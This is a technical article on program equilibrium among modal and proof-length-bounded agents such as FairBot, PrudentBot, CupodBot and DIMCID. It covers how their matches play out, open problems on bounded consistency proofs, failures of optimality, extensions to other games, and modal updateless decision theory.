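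The limitation disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of contributions, one from each player's move. Private random numbers are then enough to sustain any payoffs that the players can reach with independent strategies and that exceed their threat points. The Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs is such a game, as the formula used for εGFB shows.

### Matches between simulators and provers

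Two players who want to cooperate might choose different methods. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that εGFB and FairBot still cooperate. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with εGFB, and B the statement that εGFB cooperates with FairBot. PA proves each line:

1. □B → A, by FairBot's definition.
2. A → B, because εGFB either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
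4. B, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot therefore finds its proof and cooperates, as it does against a copy of itself, and εGFB cooperates too. CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This proof is even easier to find, because the implication follows directly from εGFB's definition, without Löb's theorem.

This argument works in PA without a theory of probability because Oesterheld treats the random choice as an extra input, an infinite string of bits. For ε = 2⁻ⁿ, εGFB cooperates outright if the first n bits are all 0, and the proof in PA can treat strings that begin this way and strings that do not as separate cases.

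PrudentBot needs an adjustment because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but εGFB cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version accepts a proof that the opponent defects with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, εGFB passes the test and the two cooperate. PA suffices for this test without the extra axiom of PA+1, because εGFB's defection results from running DefectBot rather than from a failed proof search.

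With these values of θ, and ε no greater than 2/3, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the adjusted PrudentBot and εGFB cooperate and are in equilibrium in Oesterheld's version of the game. CliqueBot still defects against all four. Oesterheld's proofs use unlimited provability, and he relies on Critch's result to argue that a bounded FairBot would behave the same way. An actual εGFB would need a bounded opponent, since it could not finish simulating an unlimited proof search. It would also usually have to run the opponent's entire proof search, so simulation does not avoid the computation needed to find proofs in these matches.

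## Whether modal results hold for bounded programs

Modal agents search for proofs without limit, so results about them apply to real programs only if the same outcomes hold for bounded searches. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues assumed that they do, writing of bounded versions that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold for such agents". In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch was nearly as confident and expected "perhaps all the theorems of Gödel–Löb provability logic" to have bounded counterparts, but by 2022 he and his co-authors were less sure.

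Readers can check the claim for each match by comparing the last row of the modal table with the results logicians have proved for the same programs with a proof limit of k. The modal results below for CupodBot and DIMCID are calculated from the agents' formulas, not taken from the papers on bounded programs.

### Where the two agree

Two modal FairBots cooperate, and so do two copies of the bounded FairBot, FBₖ, once k is large enough. The modal and bounded results also agree when FairBot plays CooperateBot or DefectBot.

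The column for the sentence an agent tries to prove suggests where bounded and unbounded searches might differ. If the sentence is true at every world, PA proves it, and a long enough search should find the proof. If the sentence is false, a sound system has no proof of it at any length, so both searches fail. The difficult sentences are false at world 0 and true from some later world onward. They are true but PA does not prove them, so an unbounded search fails. Their bounded versions mention k and typically mean that some other search of length k finds nothing. A formal system can prove such a sentence for any particular k by checking every text up to that length. Whether the agent finds a proof then depends on whether the shortest one fits within k, and GL does not represent proof length.

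Even where the outcomes agree, how large k must be depends on the opponent. In the system S of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and the sentence must include the opponent's name. Suppose k is just large enough for FBₖ to cooperate with CooperateBot, and CooperateBot is then padded with useless instructions until its name alone exceeds k symbols. FBₖ defects against the padded program, even though that program still always cooperates. So the 2014 theorem that modal agents treat behaviourally equivalent opponents alike does not hold for FBₖ at any fixed k. At best, it holds for each pair of equivalent opponents once k is large enough for that pair.

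### FairBot against CupodBot

CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, goes by the name CupodBot in Duclaux and colleagues' paper. Its modal formula is [CU(X)] ↔ ¬□¬[X(CU)], and the table for its match with FairBot is short:

| World | □[CU(FB)] | □¬[FB(CU)] | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | false | D | C |
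| 2 | false | false | D | C |

FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. PA+1 proves this, but PA does not. Each agent's search fails, so each makes its default move. Both target sentences, "CupodBot cooperates" and "FairBot defects", are of the difficult kind, false at world 0 and true at every later world.

Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for large k but could not prove it. FBₖ is unexploitable, so it cannot cooperate while CupodBotₖ defects. That leaves two alternatives to the conjectured outcome. Both programs would cooperate if FBₖ found a proof that CupodBotₖ's search fails, and both would defect if CupodBotₖ found a proof that FBₖ's search fails. In the modal version, Löb's theorem excludes both alternatives because PA never proves that a search fails. It does not exclude them in the bounded version, because for each k the system can prove that a search fails.

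The two programs are mirror images, with C and D exchanged, but this symmetry doesn't quite prove that they make opposite moves. As Critch and colleagues explained, exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker, so a sentence about cooperation and its mirror image about defection may not have equally short proofs.

### The transposition argument

Duclaux and colleagues repaired the shortcut using the exact symmetry of S between its two action constants, c_C and c_D. To *transpose* a sentence means to swap these constants throughout. Their argument has five steps.

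1. **Proofs.** Transposing every line of a proof gives an equally long proof of the transposed sentence. So a sentence has a proof of length at most k exactly when its transpose does.

2. **Names of programs.** A sentence normally refers to a program by its code number, which does not change when the constants change places. The transposed sentence would therefore still be about the original program. To avoid this, Duclaux and colleagues take the smaller of the codes of a program and its mirror image, and build both names from it. One name means "this program, with c_C and c_D as its two actions", and the other has the constants in the opposite order. Transposing the name of a program now gives the name of its mirror image. (A program that is its own mirror image gets a name without the constants. Sentences quoted inside a box need the same treatment as programs.)

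3. **Outcomes.** Run a match beside the match between the mirror images of both players. Wherever one program returns an action, its mirror image returns the other action. Wherever one searches for a proof of φ, its mirror image searches for a proof of the transpose of φ with the same limit, and by step 1 the searches succeed or fail together. Replacing both players with their mirror images therefore reverses both moves.

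4. **A program against its own mirror image.** Let a be the program's move and b the mirror image's move. Replacing both players with their mirror images gives the same match with the seats exchanged. By step 3 the player now in the first seat, which is the mirror image, plays the opposite of a. But its move was b, so b is the opposite of a.

5. **FairBot and CupodBot.** Since FBₖ and CupodBotₖ are mirror images, exactly one of them cooperates. FBₖ is unexploitable, so it is CupodBotₖ.

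The result holds for every k and agrees with the modal table. It also shows that neither program's target sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, although both sentences are true. Establishing this doesn't require estimating the length of any proof.

The argument depends on the exact symmetry of S. If the name of one action were a symbol longer than the name of the other, step 1 would fail, so the conjecture remains open for proof systems in general. The two programs must also have the same limit. If their limits differ, both can cooperate, as the following calculation, which is not from the paper, shows. Let FBₘ play CupodBotₖ, with m greater than 2ᵏ. Writing m in binary takes more than k symbols, so CupodBotₖ cannot complete a proof of any sentence that names FBₘ. Its search fails and it cooperates. This has a short proof in S, based on the fact that proofs are at least as long as their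 conclusions, so for large m FBₘ finds the proof and also cooperates.

The modal table also gives mutual cooperation for a FairBot that searches in PA+1 against a CupodBot that searches in PA. That FairBot cooperates at every world, and CupodBot cooperates from world 1 onward. The much larger limit has the same effect here as the stronger theory.

### DIMCID always defects

Critch and colleagues also introduced DIMCID ("Defect if My Cooperation Implies Defection"), which looks for a proof of at most k characters that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds such a proof and cooperates otherwise. They meant it to pre-empt exploitation. They asked how it plays against CooperateBot in an exercise marked "easy", and a footnote gives the answer as mutual cooperation.

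The footnote is wrong, as the modal version shows in two lines. Let p be the statement that DIMCID defects and q the statement that its opponent defects. "If I cooperate, you defect" is ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q, so the definition is

p ↔ □(p ∨ q).

Replacing the boxed part with ⊤ gives ⊤, and substituting ⊤ for p gives □(⊤ ∨ q), which is again equivalent to ⊤. DIMCID therefore defects at every world, whatever the value of q.

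Duclaux and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the bounded program. If p has a proof somewhat shorter than k, one more inference turns it into a proof of p ∨ q. DIMCID finds that proof and defects, which makes p true. S can prove this implication for all large k at once, so the bounded Löb theorem yields p. For every opponent, there is therefore a threshold for k above which DIMCID defects. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID defects while CooperateBot cooperates.

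The implication can be true even though CooperateBot never defects, because an implication is true whenever its antecedent is false. When DIMCID finds its proof, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the implication holds whatever the opponent does. The intuitive answer goes wrong by treating the implication as a prediction that CooperateBot will defect. CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, avoids this problem because it cooperates when it finds its proof. The antecedent is then true, so the opponent must cooperate too.

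Critch and colleagues came close to noticing the problem. Directly after the exercise, they use the bounded Löb theorem in the same way to prove that DIMCID defects against itself and against CUPOD. Their proofs start by assuming that both players provably defect, but the assumption about the opponent is unnecessary. The correction also settles another of their open problems, how DIMCID and the bounded FairBot, FBₖ, play against each other. Since DIMCID defects, FBₖ finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, so it defects too. The modal calculation gives the same result, because DIMCID is behaviourally equivalent to DefectBot in the modal setting.

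### PrudentBot with a single limit

PrudentBot is a harder case. Duclaux and colleagues define a bounded version, PrudentBotₖ, to answer another of the 2022 problems. It cooperates if it finds two proofs in S of at most k symbols, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

When PrudentBotₖ plays a copy of itself, the second target sentence, that the copy defects against DefectBot, is true for every k, but only because the copy searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and none exists. To pass the test, PrudentBotₖ must find a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails to show that DefectBot cooperates.

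Such certificates cannot always fit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches up to length k for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If there were such a proof, AntiBot would find it and cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So there is none, the search fails and AntiBot defects. A certificate of this failure would prove that AntiBot defects, which is the very proof that does not exist within k symbols. (The modal counterpart is the equation p ↔ ¬□p, Gödel's sentence.)

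AntiBot's search is a special case, however. PrudentBotₖ needs a certificate about a different sentence, that DefectBot cooperates, and this leads to an open problem in logic. "DefectBot cooperates" can be derived from a contradiction in a few lines, so a certificate that the search for it fails also shows that no proof in S much shorter than k symbols ends in a contradiction. Let Con_S(n) be the sentence that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If the certificate fits within k symbols, S proves Con_S(k − O(lg k)) in at most k + O((lg k)²) symbols. The correction terms arise mainly from writing out the number k in the proof.

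S proves Con_S(n) for every particular n, since this is a finite check. The bounded consistency problem is whether it can do so in about n symbols. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work of 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. That bound is too weak to decide the question. If ε were 1/2, it would require only a thousand symbols for n = 1,000,000, which doesn't rule out a proof of about a million symbols.

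Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove two conditional results for all large k. If the certificate does not fit, PrudentBotₖ and its copy both defect, and so do PrudentBotₖ and FBₖ. If it fits, both pairs cooperate. The table compares these results with those for the two modal versions of PrudentBot, the original and the one that makes both tests in PA, and lists PrudentBot's move first.

| Opponent | Modal, second test in PA+1 | Modal, both tests in PA | Bounded, certificate does not fit | Bounded, certificate fits |
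|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C |
| Itself | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C |
| CupodBot | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, D |

If the certificate does not fit, PrudentBotₖ behaves in all five matches like the modal agent that makes both tests in PA, as expected, since PA cannot prove that a search fails either. If the certificate does fit, PrudentBotₖ regains the cooperation of the original PrudentBot, but does not match it in every match. CupodBotₖ can now prove that PrudentBotₖ defects, so it defects too, whereas the modal CupodBot cooperates.

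Showing that every proof of Con_S(n) in S needs clearly more than n symbols would settle these matches in favour of mutual defection. A lower bound of n/2 would not be enough, since a certificate of length k could still exist. Showing that S can prove Con_S(n) in clearly fewer than n symbols, with room for the extra lines about the programs, would settle them the other way.

### The nine undecided pairs

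Duclaux and colleagues leave nine of the 78 pairings undecided, and these depend on certificates of the same kind. All nine involve either the bounded FairBot or CIMCIC, and none includes PrudentBot. If no certificate fits, the bounded FairBot or CIMCIC defects and its opponent cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues use this outcome by default in their tables, but they label it a convention and repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption.

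In one of the nine, FBₖ plays DBot, a program that runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FBₖ defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FBₖ. To cooperate in return, FBₖ would have to prove that its own search fails when it plays DefectBot.

Four of the pairings show how much information the modal description discards. In GL, CIMCIC is equivalent to FairBot, by the recipe for fixed points. CIMCIC's mirror image, DIMDID, defects if it finds a proof that its own defection implies its opponent's, and the same calculation makes it equivalent to CupodBot. The modal outcome is therefore the same in all four matches below, defection against cooperation. The bounded results are:

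| | CupodBotₖ | DIMDIDₖ |
|---|---|---|
| **FBₖ** | D, C | undecided |
| **CIMCICₖ** | undecided | D, C |

The transposition argument applies only to a program and its exact mirror image. A proof of "my opponent cooperates" and a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" may differ in length by a few lines, which doesn't affect an unlimited search but could determine whether a proof fits within k.

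The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC was another of the 2022 problems. Critch and colleagues had ruled out only the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show how the other three outcomes depend on the two proof searches. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If it doesn't, but CUPOD finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects, as in the modal calculation. Either search could succeed only if S could prove its own consistency up to about k in about k symbols.

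### An extra axiom or a larger limit

None of this refutes the claim of 2014. The original PrudentBot makes its second test in PA+1, and PrudentBotₖ makes both in S. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". That is true of their programs, which all search in S, but a program with a proof limit can check proofs in any theory with mechanically recognisable axioms. Let S+1 be S with the axiom that S is consistent, and let PB′ₖ make its first test in S and its second in S+1, both up to length k. The following sketch, which is not from any of the papers, suggests that PB′ₖ cooperates with its copy:

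1. S proves, for all k, that DefectBot defects against PB′ₖ. If PB′ₖ found a proof that DefectBot cooperates, S would be inconsistent.
2. S+1 therefore proves, for all k, that PB′ₖ defects against DefectBot.
3. This is a single proof that covers every k. Applying it to a particular k adds only some multiple of lg k symbols, so the result fits within k symbols once k is large.
4. The second test therefore succeeds when PB′ₖ plays its copy, and S can prove that it does.
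5. Only FairBot's condition remains, and the bounded Löb theorem gives mutual cooperation.

The same steps work against FBₖ. PB′ₖ also defects against CooperateBot, because no sound system proves that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. All the results Barasz and colleagues proved about PrudentBot's matches would then hold for large k, provided that the "right parameters" include the choice of theory.

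The alternative is to keep both tests in S and give the second a larger limit, K. Duclaux and colleagues mention larger budgets but do not analyse such an agent, because all the searches in their matches share one k. To settle the agent's match with itself, we would have to show that S proves, for all large k, that the second test succeeds. An argument by cases looks promising. If the copy's search of length k fails against DefectBot, S can verify this by checking every text of that length, and K can be large enough for the whole check. If the search succeeds, S has a proof of a contradiction only slightly longer than k, and so a proof of any sentence, including the one the second test needs. The second test succeeds in both cases, and the bounded Löb theorem would complete the argument.

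A complete proof would have to keep track of the lengths, which raises at least one problem. A K large enough for an exhaustive check is roughly exponential in k, so writing it out could take more than k symbols. The first search's target would then be too long to fit in any proof it covers. The program would have to contain a short rule for computing K from k, rather than K written out.

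## Which agents and games the modal description leaves out

PrudentBot improves on FairBot, but Barasz and colleagues ran into three obstacles when they looked for a definition of "best" under which some modal agent is the best. None of these obstacles comes from a limit on proof length, so they would remain even if every modal result held for bounded programs. Modal formulas also cannot describe every agent of interest, and in games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma, modal agents may have no equilibrium or too many.

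### TrollBot

On the strictest definition, X is optimal if, against every opponent, no other agent would do better than X. No agent meets this standard, because for any X there is a program Y that recognises X by its source code, defects against it, and cooperates with every other agent. X gets at most 1 against Y, while a DefectBot whose source code differs from X's gets 3. Barasz and colleagues compare this with earlier results by Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992), who found that optimal play is impossible among Turing machines that can read each other's source code.

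Y compares texts, so it is not a modal agent. No agent is optimal even against modal opponents alone, because one of them is TrollBot, which cooperates exactly when its opponent provably cooperates with DefectBot. The last agent in the table, Tester, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

| Agent | Move against DefectBot | Payoff | Move against TrollBot | TrollBot's move | Payoff |
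|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | 0 | C | C | 2 |
| DefectBot | D | 1 | D | D | 1 |
| FairBot | D | 1 | D | D | 1 |
| PrudentBot | D | 1 | D | D | 1 |
| Tester | C | 0 | D | C | 3 |

The best payoff an agent can get against DefectBot is 1, and it must defect to get it. If PA is sound, it cannot prove that such an agent cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against the agent, which then gets at most 1. Therefore no agent, modal or otherwise, can do as well as possible against both opponents.

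Barasz and colleagues state a more general result. If two modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent V, there is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. To construct it, suppose that X cooperates with V and Y defects. For large enough n, PA+n proves both moves. The new agent cooperates with its opponent if and only if PA+n proves that the opponent cooperates with V. (If X is the one that defects, the new agent looks for a proof of defection instead.)

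For example, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, while PrudentBot defects against it. An agent that cooperates only with those that provably cooperate with CooperateBot therefore gives FairBot a payoff of 2 and PrudentBot a payoff of 1, even though defecting against CooperateBot was supposed to make PrudentBot better than FairBot.

### JustBot

JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's source code. It cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

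[JB(X)] ↔ □[X(FB)]

FairBot's own move against X satisfies the same formula, so JustBot and FairBot are behaviourally equivalent, and every modal agent must treat them alike. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, that agent cooperates with FairBot and therefore with JustBot, so no modal agent can exploit JustBot.

A program that compares texts can treat FairBot and JustBot differently. Suppose it cooperates if its opponent's text is FairBot's and defects otherwise. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so both FairBot and JustBot cooperate with it. The program cooperates with FairBot, which gets 2, but defects against JustBot, which gets 0.

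Restricting opponents to modal agents makes matches easy to calculate, but a definition of optimality that considers only those opponents would rate FairBot and JustBot equally, although only FairBot is unexploitable.

### WaitFairBot

The third obstacle is a family of agents that are slow to cooperate. For each number m there is a WaitFairBot, written Wₘ here:

[Wₘ(X)] ↔ ¬□ᵐ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᵐ⊥ → [X(Wₘ)])

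On the chain of worlds, the first condition is false at worlds 0 to m, so Wₘ defects against everyone there. At any world n above m, Wₘ cooperates if and only if X cooperates with it at every world from m to n − 1. The table shows how W₁ plays against FairBot and against FB₂, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+2.

| World | W₁ against FairBot | FairBot | W₁ against FB₂ | FB₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
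| 0 | D | C | D | C |
| 1 | D | D | D | C |
| 2 | D | D | C | C |
| 3 | D | D | C | C |

FairBot defects at world 1 because W₁ defected at world 0, and FairBot's defection makes W₁ defect at every later world. FB₂ ignores worlds 0 and 1, so it is still cooperating when W₁ starts cooperating. In general, a FairBot that searches in PA+(m+1) achieves mutual cooperation with Wₘ, but not with any WaitFairBot Wₙ with n > m.

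Barasz and colleagues claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with Wₘ once m is large enough. They omitted the proof because of its length, but the chain of worlds allows a short one. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Its column for that match is D from some world n upward. Take any m ≥ n.

1. At worlds 0 to m, Wₘ defects against every agent, just as DefectBot does.
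2. X's formula is fully modalized, so X's move at world m depends only on how its opponent plays at lower worlds, against X and against the simpler agents in X's definition. Wₘ and DefectBot play identically there. X therefore makes the same move against both at world m, and that move is D.
3. At every world above m, the box in Wₘ's formula covers world m. The hypothesis ¬□ᵐ⊥ is true at world m and X defects there, so the box is false and Wₘ defects.
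4. Wₘ therefore defects against X at every world, and the two never achieve mutual cooperation.

The original footnote suggests proving instead that X itself defects against Wₘ, but this is not always true. One counterexample is an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot. Wₘ cooperates with CooperateBot from world m+1 upward, so the agent cooperates with Wₘ from world m+2 upward. By then, the agent's defection at world m has made Wₘ's box false, so Wₘ defects and the agent gets 0.

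### Agents that modal formulas cannot describe

CliqueBot and the program that exploits JustBot are outside the modal class because they react to the text of their opponents' programs. An agent can also be outside it because it reasons about all possible opponents. Barasz and colleagues mention one such agent, called Q here, that cooperates with Y if and only if some formal system proves that Y cooperates with Q and that Y is unexploitable, given the consistency of some other system. Like PrudentBot, Q defects against CooperateBot, but it does so because CooperateBot is exploitable, and it needs no reference to DefectBot.

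GL cannot express "Y is unexploitable", because the statement is about every agent that Y could meet and GL has no quantifiers. The example of JustBot shows that no modal formula describes Q even indirectly. Suppose that Q's formal system is sound, extends PA and can prove that FairBot is unexploitable. Q and FairBot then cooperate, by the usual argument from Löb's theorem. JustBot is exploitable, so a sound system cannot prove otherwise, and Q defects against it. Q therefore treats two behaviourally equivalent agents differently, which no modal agent does. Barasz and colleagues left open whether there is a tractable way to study agents of this kind.

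EsotericBot, proposed in *Yet More Modal Combat*, cooperates if a strong proof system S proves that its opponent cooperates with it and a weak system W does not prove this. The aim was to defect against CooperateBot while considering only the match being played. PrudentBot, by contrast, checks what its opponent would do against DefectBot, and a real-world opponent might notice something odd about that situation and respond to the oddness instead.

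An agent that uses two proof systems can still be a modal agent. If W is PA and S is PA+1, EsotericBot's move against X is given by □(¬□⊥ → [X(EB)]) ∧ ¬□[X(EB)], so it is a modal agent of rank 0. It cooperates with a copy of itself from world 1 upward. Other pairs of systems, such as those that include the intuitionistic arithmetic the post also suggests, would need more than GL's single box.

EsotericBot cannot cooperate with any FairBot if W can check a finished proof, although the post predicts that it will cooperate with FairBots that use a strong enough theory. A FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that EsotericBot cooperates. W can check that proof and conclude that the FairBot cooperates, so EsotericBot defects. A FairBot with a sound theory therefore never finds such a proof, and both defect. The same argument applies to PrudentBot. The post also suggests a version in which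 W and S are the same theory with different limits on proof length. This version might avoid the problem, because checking the FairBot's proof could take more steps than W allows.

### Matching pennies

Alex Mennen extended the definition of modal agents to other games. An agent needs one fully modalized formula for each available action, and GL must prove that exactly one of them is true. Each player chooses an agent, possibly at random, and receives the payoff the agent earns.

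In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random with equal probabilities. Mennen proved that the modal version has no Nash equilibrium, even if players may choose their agents at random:

1. A modal agent's move eventually stops changing as one goes up the chain, whatever its opponent does, because it depends on finitely many boxes and no box changes twice.
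2. Consider a player that, at each world after the first, makes the move that would have won at the world before. Against a modal agent, it eventually settles on the winning move. This player is not itself a modal agent, because against some opponents it would never stop changing its move.
3. For any finite set of modal agents, there is a world N by which all of them have settled against this player. A version that stops updating after world N is a modal agent, since a formula can use □⊥, □□⊥ and so on to pick out particular worlds. It beats every agent in the set.
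4. There are only countably many modal agents, so any random choice among them picks from some finite set with probability above 1 − ε, for any ε greater than 0. The other player can submit the agent that beats this whole set.
5. Each player can therefore respond to the other's strategy with one that wins with probability as close to 1 as they like. In an equilibrium, both players would have to win with probability 1, which is impossible.

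A game between modal agents can lack an equilibrium because each agent's moves are deterministic, even when players choose their agents at random. Mennen also defined agents that can randomise their moves and prove inequalities about each other's probabilities. With these agents, every finite game whose payoffs are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients) has an equilibrium, because each player can submit an agent that plays its part in an equilibrium of the original game.

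### Equilibria that groups would not abandon

A Nash equilibrium is *strong* if no group of players could all gain by changing their strategies together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In the modal version, FairBot against PrudentBot is a strong equilibrium.

This advantage does not extend to all games. Suppose three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins. If at least two proposals match, the pirates follow them, and otherwise they throw the coins overboard. Whatever strategies the pirates use, some pair could do better by agreeing to split all ten coins between themselves, and this remains true if the pirates are modal agents. A weaker but still reasonable requirement is that an equilibrium be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other choice of strategies would make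 one player better off without making another worse off.

Mennen tested this weaker requirement on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and get 2 each. If both players instead cooperate independently with probability p, each expects 1 + 8p − 7p², which reaches a maximum of about 3.29 at p = 4/7. Modal agents can do better still by coordinating on who exploits whom. Player 1 chooses at random between X₁ and X₂, and Player 2 between Y₁ and Y₂:

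| Agent | Condition for cooperating with Z |
|---|---|
| X₁ | □(¬□⊥ → ¬[Z(X₁)]) |
| X₂ | ¬□(¬□⊥ → [Z(X₂)]) |
| Y₁ | □(□⊥ → [Z(Y₁)]) |
| Y₂ | □(□⊥ → ¬[Z(Y₂)]) |

At world 0, X₁ cooperates and X₂ defects, which Player 2's agents use as a signal. From world 1 upward, Y₁ copies its opponent's move at world 0, and Y₂ does the opposite. X₁ and X₂ eventually play the opposite of the move that Player 2's agent settles on. Exactly one player cooperates in each of the four matches, and each player defects in two of them, so each player's expected payoff is 5.

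These four agents are not in equilibrium, because DefectBot exploits both X₁ and X₂. Mennen found an equilibrium with the same payoffs, but it requires each player to choose from an infinite sequence of agents of ever higher rank. He also proved that, without agents of unboundedly high rank, neither player can expect more than 2 in equilibrium. If there were a highest rank, a player whose agent was exploited by one of that rank could switch to an agent that recognises the exploiter by its behaviour and defects. He left open whether every game has a Pareto optimal equilibrium when modal agents can also randomise their moves.

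### Bargaining over several good outcomes

Löb's theorem helps two players reach an outcome that both prefer to mutual defection, but it does not help them choose among several such outcomes. A FairBot for another game could do its part of a particular deal if it can prove that the other player will do theirs, and otherwise fall back on the Nash equilibrium. If the two players have different deals in mind, both fall back on the equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues observed that such agents turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem without offering a way to solve it. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) notes that research on programs that read each other's code concentrates on Nash equilibria, and studies instead what happens when players fail to coordinate on one.

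Suppose the fallback gives both players 0, and they can reach payoffs of (3, 2), (2, 3) or any mixture of these and the fallback. If one player accepts every deal that beats the fallback, the other can insist on its own best deal. If the players average their ideas of a fair deal, each has a reason to exaggerate.

Under one proposal, each player has a point they consider fair and accepts any deal that gives the other player no more than that point does. Suppose Player 1 considers (3, 2) fair and Player 2 considers (2, 3) fair. Each then allows the other at most 2, so they settle on (2, 2). Both get less than they would at (2.5, 2.5), but neither gains by exaggerating. If Player 1 had considered (2.5, 2.5) fair, Player 1 would still have got 2, and Player 2 would have got 2.5.

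Modal agents can follow this rule by going through a shared list of deals and, for each one, searching for a proof that the other player will accept it. They have to use a stronger theory for each successive deal. To see why, suppose A accepts deals 1 and 2, and B accepts deals 2 and 3. The table shows which deal each agent tries to carry out when all searches use PA, and when the search for deal i uses PA+i.

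| World | A, all in PA | B, all in PA | A, rising theories | B, rising theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | fallback | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | fallback | fallback | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | fallback | fallback | 2 | 2 |

A moves on to deal 2 only after its search for deal 1 has failed. PA cannot prove that this search fails, so B cannot prove in PA that A will carry out deal 2. PA+2 can prove it, and the players reach the deal that both accept.

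The list also has to rank better deals first, and both players must use the same list. This is a much stronger requirement than anything two FairBots need. Forum participants suggested having agents draw deals at random, or replacing the list with an agreed set of areas on the payoff graph. Both suggestions reduce how much the players must agree on beforehand, but they still require some agreement.

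### Modal decision theories

In a modal decision problem, one agent chooses an action, and formulas specify which outcome follows. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Vladimir Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2017) restates updateless decision theory (UDT) in this way. Modal UDT goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, checking each available action for each outcome. It takes the first action for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this outcome". In a comment on the post, Benja Fallenstein welcomed being able to compare UDT and modal agents in the same framework.

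Modal UDT has the kind of optimality theorem that modal agents lack. For each problem in which the outcome provably depends only on the agent's action, and not on how the agent chose it, there is a theory PA+n with which modal UDT gets the best available outcome. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any rival decision theory. Once UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome results, UDT's search will find that action and outcome unless it has already found an outcome at least as good.

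The value of n depends on the problem, and no single n is enough for all of them. For any fixed version of UDT, there is a problem that rewards an agent for acting differently from that version and punishes it for acting the same way. That version of UDT fails on this problem, while an agent that always takes the other action succeeds. Whether this counts against UDT depends on whether we compare it with a different agent or with UDT taking a different action. As *Third-person counterfactuals* explains, the optimality theorem compares it with a different agent. UDT could not have done better by choosing another action, because the problem would have punished that action too.

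The theorem also does not cover problems that depend on what PA can prove about the agent's action. Suppose that action 2 always gives a middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it gives the worst. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT with PA does not:

| World | Modal UDT's action | Outcome |
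|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | worst |
| 1 | 2 | middling |
| 2 | 2 | middling |

UDT takes action 1 only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that UDT does not take action 1. UDT can therefore prove that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, so it takes action 2. Searching in PA+1 solves this problem, but each stronger theory has a similar one. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* considers a version that uses a stronger theory for each successive search, and reports that an agent with one fixed action can still outperform it in environments that predict what it will do. FairBot is such an environment for its opponent, because its move depends on what PA proves about the opponent's move. The optimality theorem therefore does not apply to matches between modal agents.

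### How much contrived opponents should count

Barasz and colleagues answer their own objections by arguing that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore what their opponents will do, while others, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, respond to it sensibly. Barasz and colleagues see no reason to expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. This defence is reasonable, since an opponent can be designed to punish any behaviour, and failing against such an opponent is weak evidence about an agent's quality.

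It is hard to say which opponents are contrived. TrollBot seems perverse because its move depends on how its opponent plays against DefectBot, in a match TrollBot has no part in. PrudentBot's move also depends on that match, though it favors opponents that defect against DefectBot rather than those that cooperate. Some of PrudentBot's failures are also against opponents that are not strange. For example, it defects against a FairBot that differs from the original only in using PA+1, which has one more true axiom than PA.

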